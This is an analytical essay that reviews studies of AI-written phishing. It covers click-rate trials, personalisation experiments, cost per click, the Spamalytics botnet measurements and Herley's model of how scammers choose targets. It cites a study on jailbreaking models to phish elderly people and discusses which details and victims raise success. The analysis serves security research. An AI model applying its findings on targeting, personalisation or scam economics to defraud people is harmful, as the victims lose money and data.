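GPT-4 did worse in an earlier and much smaller trial. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, recruited 112 people around university campuses in 2023 and offered them a Starbucks gift card by email. They divided the participants at random into four groups:

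| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| An old scam email about Starbucks (control) | 19–28% |
| GPT-4, from a one-sentence request | 30–44% |
| Human experts with a psychological checklist | 69–79% |
| GPT-4, guided by experts with the checklist | 43–81% |

The lower figure in each row is based on everyone in the group. The higher figure leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up survey, since they may never have seen the email. The checklist, known as the V-Triad, covers whether an email is credible, is relevant to the recipient, and looks and behaves as the recipient would expect.

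The human experts' email initially did about twice as well as GPT-4's, but much of the gap was probably due to how people used the model. The experts' email included a logo and the participant's name and university, while GPT-4's plain email didn't mention the university. GPT-4's results improved a lot when the researchers refined the request and added a logo.

Each group also had only about 28 people, so the difference between 19% for the old scam and 30% for GPT-4 is about three people. At that size, a measured rate of 30% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 49%. The experts' lead over the plain GPT-4 email is too large to be chance, but the trial can't reliably show how much better the GPT-4 email was than the old scam. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a follow-up trial, reports 54% for both AI and human experts, but with messages personalised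 for each recipient.

Other trials of generic AI-written phishing mostly agree with the result from the American university. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. The AI-written emails were tailored to each organisation but not to each person. According to Chen and colleagues, the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is cheaper and weaker than GPT-4, also from 2023. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports that click rates in the trial exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly in smaller companies, and that the AI's messages sometimes did better than conventional ones.

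Czybik and colleagues tested an email written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against a human-written one at a German university. The GPT-4o email, an invitation to a survey about internal communication, had a click rate of 3.7%. The human-written email, a password-reset message from the university's own training programme, had a rate of 4.1%. They drew 65 and 79 clicks respectively, too few for the difference to be meaningful. The emails also covered different topics, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the writing.

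Older models may have been worse than people at writing phishing emails. Bethany and colleagues describe an experiment in which human-written phishing emails deceived participants more often than emails by GPT-3, a model from 2020. If that result is right, AI became as good as ordinary professional writers at this task sometime between 2020 and 2023.

### Why click rates don't compare across studies

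GPT-4's phishing messages had a click rate of 30–44% in a 2023 trial, while those of its successor, GPT-4o, had a click rate of 3.7% in a trial a couple of years later. The two trials treated their participants very differently, so the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI's models became ten times worse at phishing.

The people who got the Starbucks email had signed up to receive marketing emails and expected an Amazon gift card for taking part, so an offer of another gift card fitted what they were waiting for. At the German university, all staff received a briefing about phishing a week before the emails started, with links to training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The briefing, which the administration and the staff council had insisted on, probably lowered the click rate.

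Control messages also vary, so an AI's email can look impressive beside an old, clumsy scam and mediocre beside an expert's best work. The control email in the follow-up to the Starbucks trial had a click rate of 12%, against 19–28% in the original. An AI could therefore beat its control by a wider margin in the second trial without being any better.

The studies also calculate click rates differently. Czybik and colleagues divided clicks by the number of emails delivered, which excluded the roughly 10% that failed to arrive. Ho and colleagues left out employees who hadn't logged in to their email during the study. Both methods give a higher click rate than dividing by the number of messages sent, which is what a criminal's costs depend on.

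Results also vary between workplaces. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), an analysis of more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organisations over three years, found large differences, for example between industries. Tolsdorf and colleagues report that published click rates in hospitals alone range from 2% to 55%. A comparison between two lures is therefore only reliable when the same researchers send both to randomly chosen members of the same group.

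Nearly all these trials also remove an obstacle that real criminals face. The organisations set their spam filters to let the test emails through, because otherwise the filters would have stopped many of them. In San Diego, somebody set up this exemption incorrectly for one group in the third month and another in the fourth, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all the emails. Those emails were stock templates, which a filter may recognise more easily than fresh text. But the errors show that even a lure with a 30% click rate achieves little if a filter blocks it.

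Bethany and colleagues report that over 60 days their university's systems detected 18,693 phishing attempts, while another 934, about 5% of the total, got past them and caused an incident. If only 5% of messages arrived and 12% of those led to a click, 0.6% of all messages sent would lead to a click. This is only an illustration, because the attempts counted may not have been single emails, and messages from a hijacked internal account probably get through more often.

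### What a click leaves out

In some attacks a click is enough, because the page itself can install malicious software. More often the page asks for a password, which the victim can still decline to enter. How many decline depends on the lure. In the German hospital trial, 31% of staff clicked and 26% used the login page, or about 85% of those who clicked. At the American university, only 44% of those who clicked entered data. The share was 50% for the supervisor's request and 23% for the job offer.

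The supervisor's email was better at both steps. It drew 4.6 times as many clicks per recipient as the job offer, and about ten times as many people entered data, so counting only clicks would understate its advantage here. Counting only clicks can also overstate a lure's advantage, because someone who clicks to read about vacation policy may become suspicious when the page asks for a password. The San Diego trial did not test whether this happens.

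Some people may also click out of curiosity or type in false details. To protect the staff, the German researchers did not store or check what people entered, so the share who gave away a real password may be even lower than 26%. Some clicks also come from security software, which follows links to inspect them. Ho and colleagues removed visits by Microsoft's automated scanner from part of their data.

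Chen and colleagues point out that most research on AI-written phishing only assesses whether the messages look plausible, and that much less of it measures whether recipients click, disclose information or pay. A fluent message may still fail, as the password-reset emails in San Diego did with 98% of recipients.

### How much of the range GPT-4 already covered

When the topic and sender were fixed, an ordinary model from 2023 wrote lures almost as effective as a competent professional's. The test on 9,129 employees is the best evidence for this, because the model and the human writer had the same task and the groups were large. The Starbucks trial gives a lower estimate. The plain GPT-4 email closed between a fifth and a third of the gap between the old scam and the experts' email, and the version with expert guidance closed between half and all of it. I would give the larger trial much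 more weight, though its human writer was a communications professional, and a practised fraudster might have done better.

GPT-4's prose therefore added little to the click rate for criminals who already wrote well or copied good templates. Those who wrote badly had more to gain, but the trials don't measure this directly because none of them included error-filled emails by someone with poor English. The closest comparison is with the old Starbucks scam. GPT-4's click rate was about 1.6 times as high, a difference of three clicks.

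Most of the 17-fold range in San Diego probably came from the story and the supposed sender. A model can suggest stories, but there is little evidence that it chooses well. GPT-4o's survey invitation, which the researchers picked from its three suggestions, did no better than a standard password-reset email. Today's models are much stronger and may choose better, but an attacker can already get most of the benefit by copying lures that work.

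A click rate can't exceed 100%, which also limits how much better a generic lure can get. An email that every recipient clicked would have only 3.2 times the click rate of the San Diego vacation notice.

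## What targeting adds, and what it costs

Targeting means choosing whom to approach and sometimes also fitting the message to each person, which is called personalisation. Suppose a criminal has a fake invoice and a list of a company's 1,000 employees. Sending the invoice only to the five people who pay invoices makes each message far more likely to succeed, without any change to the text. Sending it to all 1,000 with each person's name and current project added makes the text more convincing, but 995 of the recipients still can't pay an invoice.

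Attackers often use the same research to choose a victim and to word the email, so it is easy to mistake the effect of choosing the victim for the effect of the wording. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Barracuda Networks, which found that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Taken literally, those figures make a spear-phishing email nearly 2,000 times as likely to lead to a breach as an ordinary phishing email. In the trials below, personalised emails get at most about five times as many clicks as generic ones. If Barracuda's figures are even roughly right, most of the difference must come from something other than personalised wording, such as choosing victims with valuable access or working harder after the click.

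### A trial on 7,741 university staff

The largest test of AI personalisation took place at the Technical University of Braunschweig, the German university where GPT-4o's generic survey invitation did no better than a password-reset email. Czybik and colleagues started with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees. They searched the web for each address and found some public information about 4,010 of the employees (52%).

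Their software kept the first five search results for each person and passed them to small open models running on a single graphics card. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 extracted the facts about the person, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 combined them into a profile. Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, then chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders, and a fine-tuned copy of it wrote the email. The emails were mostly conference invitations, seminar announcements and requests to collaborate. These models were much weaker than the best commercial ones. The researchers avoided commercial models partly for privacy and partly because a criminal might not want an AI company to see the requests.

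For comparison, a senior researcher who specialised in phishing wrote to 100 randomly chosen people who also had public information online. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, and used the same invented senders. The remaining staff received one of the two generic emails.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
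| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by the researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The researcher did more than twice as well as the AI. With 99 recipients, a measured rate of 24% could reflect a true rate of about 17% to 34%, so the lead is not due to chance, but it reflects the work of only one specialist.

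### How much the personal details added

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate (a factor of 2.74). They divide 10.8%, the combined click rate for personalised emails written by the AI and by the researcher, by 3.9%, the rate for all generic emails. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, gives a factor of 2.4, which matches the 10.0% click rate for the AI's personalised emails divided by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email.

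The 10.0% is slightly too low because it is the share of emails sent that were clicked, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. The AI's rate is 10.4% of emails delivered.

A larger correction goes in the other direction. Every personalised email went to someone with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. These two groups might click at different rates whatever the email. To check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, and the paper's appendix reports what happened:

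| Recipients and email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public information, generic email | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |
| Public information, generic email | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Public information, email personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |

People with public information about them were 1.6 times as likely as those without it to click on a generic email. This may be because the group without it included more neglected accounts, since more of the emails to that group failed to arrive. Personalisation raised the click rate by a further factor of 1.8. The two factors multiply to 2.9, so on a multiplicative scale about 45% of the apparent tripling came from who received the emails.

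The factor of 1.8 is an average over both generic emails. Compared with GPT-4o's survey invitation, which 6.8% of people with public information clicked, personalisation multiplied clicks by only 1.5. That comparison is based on 18 clicks and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Compared with the human-written email, which 4.9% clicked, the factor was 2.1. The topic may also explain some of the increase, because academics may be more tempted by a conference invitation than by a password reset, even without their names in it.

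The researcher's emails had about four times the click rate of the generic ones among similar people. Fitting a message to its reader can therefore raise click rates a lot, and these small models achieved only part of that gain. In a small side test with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, which suggests that stronger models would close some of the gap.

### Why the richest profiles led to fewer clicks

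Czybik and colleagues split the recipients of the AI's personalised emails into three groups by profile length. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group, and 6.3% for those with the longest.

They attribute this to how the model used the profiles. When it had only a few facts, it repeated them, so the email was short and clearly about the reader. When it had many, it paraphrased and included less relevant material. As evidence, they measured the share of each profile's words that reappeared in the email, and found a median of 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones. They also compared the most frequent words in each profile and email, and found very little overlap for 70% of people with long profiles, against 65% and 62% for the other two groups.

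These differences are small for something that is supposed to have halved the click rate. The first measure is also biased, because the longer a profile is, the smaller the share of it that a short email can repeat.

Personalisation doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles but added almost nothing for those with long ones. People with long profiles seem to have resisted the personalised emails in particular, rather than being more careful in general. About 5.5% of them clicked on the generic emails, close to the 6.0% for everyone else with public information. The 5.5% is only ten clicks, though, so it doesn't settle the matter. Perhaps they were senior academics who already get many unwanted conference invitations, but the trial didn't record anyone's job.

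Collecting more data about a person did not help these models deceive that person. Attackers with weak models may do best by targeting people they know a little about.

### One email for a whole group

A much smaller trial seems to show a far larger effect. In Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, the follow-up to the Starbucks trial, 101 people from around American universities signed up to receive what they thought were marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

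| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

GPT-4o searched the web for each participant and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. Both are models from 2024. The profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. In another 8% the software found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it found the wrong person. A criminal might do worse, because when participants signed up they had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to identify.

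The control email makes the other three look better than they should. The researchers took it from spam in their own inboxes, an invitation to a research workshop that charged a fee, and toned it down until email providers stopped blocking it. The experts' email offered a place on a research project at a well-known university. So the two emails differed in topic, quality and whether they asked for money. The 12% also represents only three people.

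The experts also sent the same email to all 24 people in their group, with each person's name added. It described a project broad enough to suit almost any student or researcher. It got as many clicks as the emails that the AI had researched and written one by one, even though about 40% of the answers from people who got the AI's emails mentioned the personal details as a reason for trust, twice the share in the experts' group. The trial therefore shows that a well-chosen offer gets more clicks than old spam, but not whether individual details add anything to a good offer.

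It also doesn't show that AI had caught up with a person who researches each target, because nobody in this trial did that. In Braunschweig, a person did research each target and easily beat the AI. The models there were weaker, so the two results are compatible.

The AI's emails had a 54% click rate, but with only about 25 people in each group, the true rate could be anywhere between 35% and 71%. A formatting error in 11 of the experts' 24 emails shows how unstable such figures are. It turned a large block of text into one long link, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct version.

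Heiding and colleagues also tested whether AI could recognise such emails by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o how suspicious each of 381 emails was. Of these, 363 were phishing. Claude flagged 97% of the phishing emails, including all 51 AI-written ones from the trial, and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of those 51. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so Claude's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make it useless as a filter in a busy office. Claude also missed 19% of the ordinary phishing emails, which should have been easy to recognise.

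Screening an email with the leading models of 2025 costs 0.3 to 0.9 cents, while the attacker in the same study spends about five cents on each email. But the defender has to screen every email. If 1% of email is phishing, an estimate the researchers quote, the defender spends 34 to 89 cents for every phishing email screened.

### Which details help

The Braunschweig trial compared personalised emails with generic ones but did not vary the details one at a time. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) did so in a survey of 180 working Americans. Participants supplied facts about their jobs, which GPT-4o used to write each person eight phishing emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants then rated the emails and chose what they would do with each.

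| Details given to the model | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

These percentages are stated intentions from people who knew that every message was simulated phishing. They are weak evidence about real inboxes, but the comparison between levels is still useful. Going from the least detail to the most raised the share who said they would click by a factor of about 1.35. The most detailed level was the only one with a clearly higher share than the least detailed.

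Naming a colleague seems to have made participants more willing to click. At the top level, 300 of the 358 messages mentioned the colleague, and participants said they would click on 47% of those. Calculated from the published figures, the rate for the other 58 was only about 21%, lower than for messages that named just the employer. GPT-4o decided which messages mentioned the colleague, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. However, it is harder for an outsider to find out who someone works with, and on what, than to find their job title, and the participants had provided this information themselves.

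Wrong details made some participants suspicious. One doubted a message about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any, and another because the supposed sender belonged to a team that didn't exist. Generic emails avoid such mistakes because they aren't tailored to the recipient. If an attacker's software often picks the wrong person or guesses at their work, the attacker could lose much of the benefit of personalisation.

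More detail also made people who would not click less likely to say they would report the message (28%, down from 37%) and more likely to say they would just delete it. That could matter more to a large campaign than a few extra clicks, since one report can lead an employer to warn everyone else.

Social media offers a different kind of detail. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports that five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, wrote almost 18,000 emails based on the public posts of 200 Instagram users. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough, and each email cost less than one cent. Most emails contained only one or two true details, such as a recent trip, and the model invented the rest.

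Seventy people rated screenshots of the emails on a scale from 1 to 5 for how suspicious they were. The researchers didn't send the AI's emails to anyone. The AI's emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44. Harmless office emails scored about 3, so people found the AI's phishing no more suspicious than ordinary mail. But the raters were not the Instagram users, so they couldn't notice if a personal detail was wrong. The AI's emails were also better written than the real phishing, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of personalisation, and they don't measure clicks or the intention to click.

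Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which information about people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. That is a factor of 4.5, close to what the researcher in Braunschweig achieved. Like Francia's survey, the experiment suggests that relationships are the most useful thing to know about a target.

*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, did record real clicks. Engineering students clicked much more often on emails that AI had personalised than on a generic one, and getting the recipient's name right was essential. However, the students who received the personalised emails had volunteered through a form in their cybersecurity and machine learning courses, while the university's IT department supplied the other group. As in Braunschweig, differences between the recipients may explain part of the gap.

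### Choosing vulnerable people

Criminals can also choose people who seem easier to deceive or have more to lose, such as older people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails, offering things like free coffee at a charity event. The models came from Meta, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

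Twelve people (11%) clicked. The researchers sent 268 emails, so the rate per email was about 4.5%. The trial had no younger group for comparison, so it can't show that older people are easier to deceive. The rate per email is close to that of the generic emails in Braunschweig, but the two trials differ too much for a meaningful comparison. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and members of a computer club may be more alert than other people their age.

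These 12 people had only opened a link, though the researchers call them "compromised". One of them, a retired doctor aged 85, said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the payment.

The case for targeting older people rests more on how much they lose. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen quote, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, in more than 147,000 cases. That is about $33,000 per case, compared with an average of $20,699 per complaint across all ages in 2025. If older victims lose 1.6 times the average, a criminal who writes only to them could take 1.6 times as much money with the same email and click rate. Choosing targets can therefore raise the harm per success (h in the formula) as well as the chance of success, whereas personalisation mainly affects the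 chance.

### What a click costs

The researcher in Braunschweig was much better at deception than the AI but much slower. The researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, or 7 minutes each, while the AI took about 45 seconds each.

Czybik and colleagues put the AI's cost at about $120 for 4,010 emails, or three cents each, most of it for renting a graphics card at $2 an hour. Elsewhere they give a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, or four and a half cents each. The table below uses three cents and adds one cent per email for web domains, which spammers must keep replacing because filters start blocking them. The one-cent estimate comes from Heiding and colleagues, as do the two hourly wages, $2.25 (roughly the world average) and $34.55 (the American average). The last two columns show what would happen if each method reached the same 3,310 people.

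| Method | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click | Clicks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic email | $0.01 | 5.9% | $0.17 | 194 | $33 |
| Personalised by AI | $0.04 | 10.4% | $0.39 | 344 | $132 |
| Personalised by a person at $2.25 an hour | $0.27 | 24.2% | $1.12 | 802 | $902 |
| Personalised by a person at $34.55 an hour | $4.04 | 24.2% | $16.67 | 802 | $13,375 |

At the American wage, a click costs 43 times as much when a human writes the email as when the AI does. Even at the world average wage, it costs about three times as much. With the higher estimate of four and a half cents, the AI's cost per click rises to 53 cents, still less than the human's. The generic email is the cheapest of all, but it deceives the fewest people.

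When targets are scarce and labour is cheap, a criminal can make more profit with a skilled human writer than with an AI, even though each click costs more. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136, so a click is worth about $3.20. On those assumptions, writing to the 3,310 people would make a profit of about $970 with the AI and about $1,660 with the low-paid human writer. The writer on an American wage would lose the criminal more than $10,000.

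If there are plenty of targets, spending the money on more emails gets more clicks than spending it on the cheap writer. The $902 that pays for the writer would also pay for AI emails to about 22,500 people. At the same click rate, these would produce around 2,300 clicks instead of 802.

The value of a click is the least well-supported number in this calculation. Heiding and colleagues found no good measurements of conversion rates for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. At 0.6%, a click is worth 82 cents, and even the cheap human writer would lose money.

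The paper's cost comparison is less favourable to people than it should be, because it counts 30 minutes of expert time for each email even though everyone in that group received the same text. If the experts spent 30 minutes on that text in total, they spent little more than a minute per recipient, about the same as the comparison assumes for the AI. When the targets have enough in common, a person can write one good email and send it to all of them.

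The AI method also has a start-up cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their software took 260 hours to build, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage, and that a criminal would recover this after writing to 9,878 people. This estimate is based on their volunteers' 54% click rate. At the 10.4% rate from Braunschweig, with everything else unchanged, the criminal would have to write to about 66,000 people, and at the lowest conversion rate would never recover the money. Someone who copies or buys existing software avoids most of this expense.

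All these calculations assume that the emails arrive. When the researchers in Braunschweig tested the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails, probably because there was little in the wording for it to recognise. But the campaign reused a few sender names, and Czybik and colleagues point out that a filter could have blocked the emails once somebody had noticed the pattern. A criminal who sends more emails has to keep changing such details, or a filter may block the rest after the first few reports.

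## Why crude lures can pay

Sending an email costs so little that a criminal can profit from a lure that almost everyone ignores. The success rate the criminal needs depends on how much each victim pays and how much the criminal spends on people who respond but never pay. For some scams, those people cost the criminal so much that a worse lure earns more than a better one.

### 28 sales from 350 million emails

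In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured the success rate of real spam by getting inside Storm, the botnet that sent it. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and can command remotely. Storm's infected machines collected their address lists and email templates from the criminals' servers through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the templates that passed through them. People received spam they would have received anyway, but anyone who clicked a changed link reached a harmless copy of the criminals' website.

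The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy that mainly sold drugs for "male enhancement". It ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 attempted purchases amount to one for every 12.4 million emails. The copied site showed an error message at checkout, so nobody knows how many of the 28 shoppers would have paid. Their baskets totaled $2,731.88, an average of just under $100.

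The researchers estimated that about 1.5% of Storm's machines passed through their intermediaries. On that basis, the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million over a year if it sent spam continuously. The spammers probably had to give about half of that to the business that supplied the drugs.

Even so, the margins were thin. Other criminals charged a little under $80 per million spam emails, so sending these 350 million that way would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times what the emails brought in. Since Storm kept sending them, Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and had to pay for little more than a few good programmers. Their evidence is that the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of email providers as the emails that spread Storm itself, which only the owners could have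 sent. If they are right, such a low conversion rate was profitable only for people who already controlled a way to send the emails.

The buyers wanted the product, so an advertisement for drugs is not a typical fraud. Storm also sent plainly deceptive lures. One told people that a friend had sent them an electronic postcard and that they needed to install software to see it. The real software would have infected their computer, but the researchers replaced it with a harmless substitute. Out of 83.7 million of these emails, 316 led someone to run the substitute, about one in 265,000.

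That is 47 times the pharmacy's rate, but the postcard email drew only 1.5 times as many visits per message. Most of the difference came after the click. Of the postcard site's visitors, 8.3% ran the program, while 0.27% of the pharmacy's visitors tried to buy something. People are much less willing to spend $100 than to install free software, so a conversion rate depends heavily on what the criminal asks for.

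Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. The campaign they studied produced only 28 purchases, and an identical one could easily have produced 20 or 36.

### Herley's model

A person who ignored the pharmacy email cost the spammers almost nothing. In many other frauds, a reply starts a conversation that somebody has to keep going, and most of these conversations end without a payment. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley worked out how this affects whom a scammer should pursue.

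In a population of N people, M are viable targets, meaning that attacking them would yield money. The victim density is d = M/N. An attacker makes a net gain of G by pursuing a viable target and loses the follow-up cost, C, by pursuing anyone else.

The scammer can't see who is viable and will make two kinds of mistake, missing some viable targets and wasting time on other people. Herley describes the results with two rates. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets whom the scammer pursues, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people whom the scammer pursues. The expected return is then:

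E(R) = N × [d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C]

A scammer who pursues everyone has tp = 1 and fp = 1. This is profitable if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to:

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, there are 99 failures for every success, so the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Suppose a scammer gains $2,000 from each victim, spends $20 on each failure and pursues 10,000 people, of whom 100 are viable. The victims bring in $200,000 and the other 9,900 people cost $198,000, leaving a profit of $2,000. With one fewer victim, the scammer would lose $20. If failures cost nothing, a single victim is enough for a profit, and the scammer has no reason to leave anyone out.

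When the density is too low for pursuing everyone to pay, the scammer has to choose. Herley supposes that the scammer can give each person a score for how promising they look, then start with the highest scores and work down. Viable targets are common near the top of the list and become rarer further down. The scammer should stop when the next group of people contains only one viable target for every G/C others, because at that point the gain just covers the waste. Setting the derivative of the expected return with respect to fp to zero gives the same rule:

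dtp/dfp = (1 − d)/d × C/G

The left side is how quickly the scammer picks up viable targets relative to non-viable ones, each measured as a share of its own group. This ratio is highest at the top of the list. Herley calls the stopping point the optimal operating point. If the density falls, the right side rises, and the scammer has to stop nearer the top. A fall in density therefore hurts the scammer twice, because there are fewer viable targets and a smaller share of them is profitable to pursue.

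In Herley's example, a scammer given one viable and one non-viable person picks the viable one 90% of the time. A success gains the scammer nine times what a failure costs.

| | 10% of people viable | 1% of people viable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viable targets pursued | 81.8% | 34% |
| Share of other people pursued | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| People pursued, per 100,000 | 24,600 | 1,630 |
| Victims, per 100,000 | 8,180 | 340 |

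The density of people who would pay falls tenfold, but the number of victims falls 24-fold. At the lower density, the scammer never contacts two-thirds of the people who would have paid, because finding them would cost more than they would bring in.

The effect becomes extreme at lower densities. If the gain is 100 times the cost and the density of viable targets falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the same scammer finds about a thousand times fewer victims. But the scam was barely worth running even at the higher density. In a population of 200 million, that density means 2,000 viable targets, of whom the scammer can profitably pursue only about four. At the lower density there are 200, and the expected number of victims is close to zero.

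The result also depends on Herley's assumption that the scores of viable and non-viable people follow two overlapping bell curves, which makes near-certain victims extremely rare. If a few people had an unmistakable sign of being viable, the scammer would keep pursuing them at any density, and the fall would be closer to tenfold. Being on a list of people who have already paid a scammer might come close to such a sign.

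### Why an absurd story can earn more

The "Nigerian" scam is an advance-fee fraud, in which an email promises the victim a share of a fortune but asks for fees first. Herley found that 51% of the scam emails collected on one website mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. By then the story was a well-known joke, and the scammers could just as easily have claimed to write from Portugal or Switzerland.

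Herley argues that the email itself sorts the targets. Sending it is almost free, but each reply begins a correspondence that takes the scammer's time. An absurd story puts off people who would have become suspicious after the scammer had spent hours on them, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

In this invented comparison, each victim again brings in $2,000 and every other reply costs $20:

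| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 500 |
| Victims | 60 | 40 |
| Gains | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of the other replies | $198,800 | $9,200 |
| Profit | −$78,800 | $70,800 |

The plausible story gets 20 times as many replies and deceives 60 people into paying, compared with 40 for the less convincing email, yet it loses money. A rational scammer would therefore choose the less convincing email, which also does less harm because it has fewer victims.

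Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on success rates for his theory. He counted the emails scammers sent but did not measure which ones made money. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails and earn almost nothing, while a few scammers with better stories take most of the money. A website that collects scam emails probably also receives mainly the ones people easily recognise.

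The same article offers simpler explanations, which don't require the scammer to repel anyone on purpose. Many of the scammers are Nigerian and learned the method from friends and relatives who had succeeded with it. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and a scammer in Nigeria can show them an office and a fake official much more easily there than in Romania. A story about stolen oil money also suits Nigeria.

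Other evidence supports the part of Herley's argument about the time scammers spend on each target. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plays the victim and chats with real scammers. Nigerian scammers used the code word "alaye" early in these chats to check whether they were talking to another scammer, so that they could stop if they were. They evidently still wanted to avoid wasting time.

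But scammers don't need an absurd story to keep the victim density high. Park, Jones and colleagues (2014) describe how advance-fee fraud had already moved on from simple mass emails to stories aimed at users of classified advertisements and dating sites. They studied scammers who offered fake payments to people selling things on Craigslist, an American classifieds website. Someone who has just advertised a laptop expects a stranger to offer money for it. Choosing such people raises the victim density, as the absurd story does, but it doesn't drive anyone away and it lets scammers tell a much more believable lie.

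### What changes when follow-up is cheap

In the example with a gain of $2,000, the follow-up cost determines how rare victims can be before pursuing everyone who replies stops paying:

| Follow-up cost per person | Density needed | One victim in every |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 9.1% | 11 people |
| $20 | 0.99% | 101 people |
| $2 | 0.10% | 1,001 people |
| $0.20 | 0.01% | 10,001 people |

Twenty dollars pays for about nine hours of work at the world average wage in the previous section, or 35 minutes at the American one. The 20 cents is an assumed cost for a conversation run by a language model. That amount would pay for four to seven of the AI-personalised emails in the Braunschweig trial.

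Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted a change of this kind a few months after ChatGPT came out. They argued that scammers had always received enough replies but were limited by the labour of talking people into paying. A language model could do that work day and night in any language, so one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. Scammers would no longer need to screen out everyone but the most gullible. They also expected the number of potential victims to grow, because many more people would believe a subtle and flexible scammer than would believe a Nigerian prince.

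The point about labour holds even if the model is bad at scamming people. In the earlier example, human scammers pursued 10,000 people, found 100 victims and made a $2,000 profit. Suppose an AI convinces only two of those 100. The scam brings in $4,000 and wastes about $2,000 on everyone else, so the profit is the same.

The AI did much less harm, however. It took $4,000 from its victims, while the human scammers took $200,000. To take as much, the AI would need 500,000 replies instead of 10,000. Cheap follow-up can therefore make low-skill scams profitable long before they do as much harm as high-skill ones. The comparison also favours the AI, because the human scammers were only just breaking even.

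Cheap follow-up also makes a scammer less likely to run out of money before the first success. Herley considers a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts. The money runs out after 500 attempts, and there is about a 60% chance that none of them has worked, even though each success might bring in $20,000. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget would pay for 50,000 attempts and produce about 50 successes, and the chance that none would work is practically zero.

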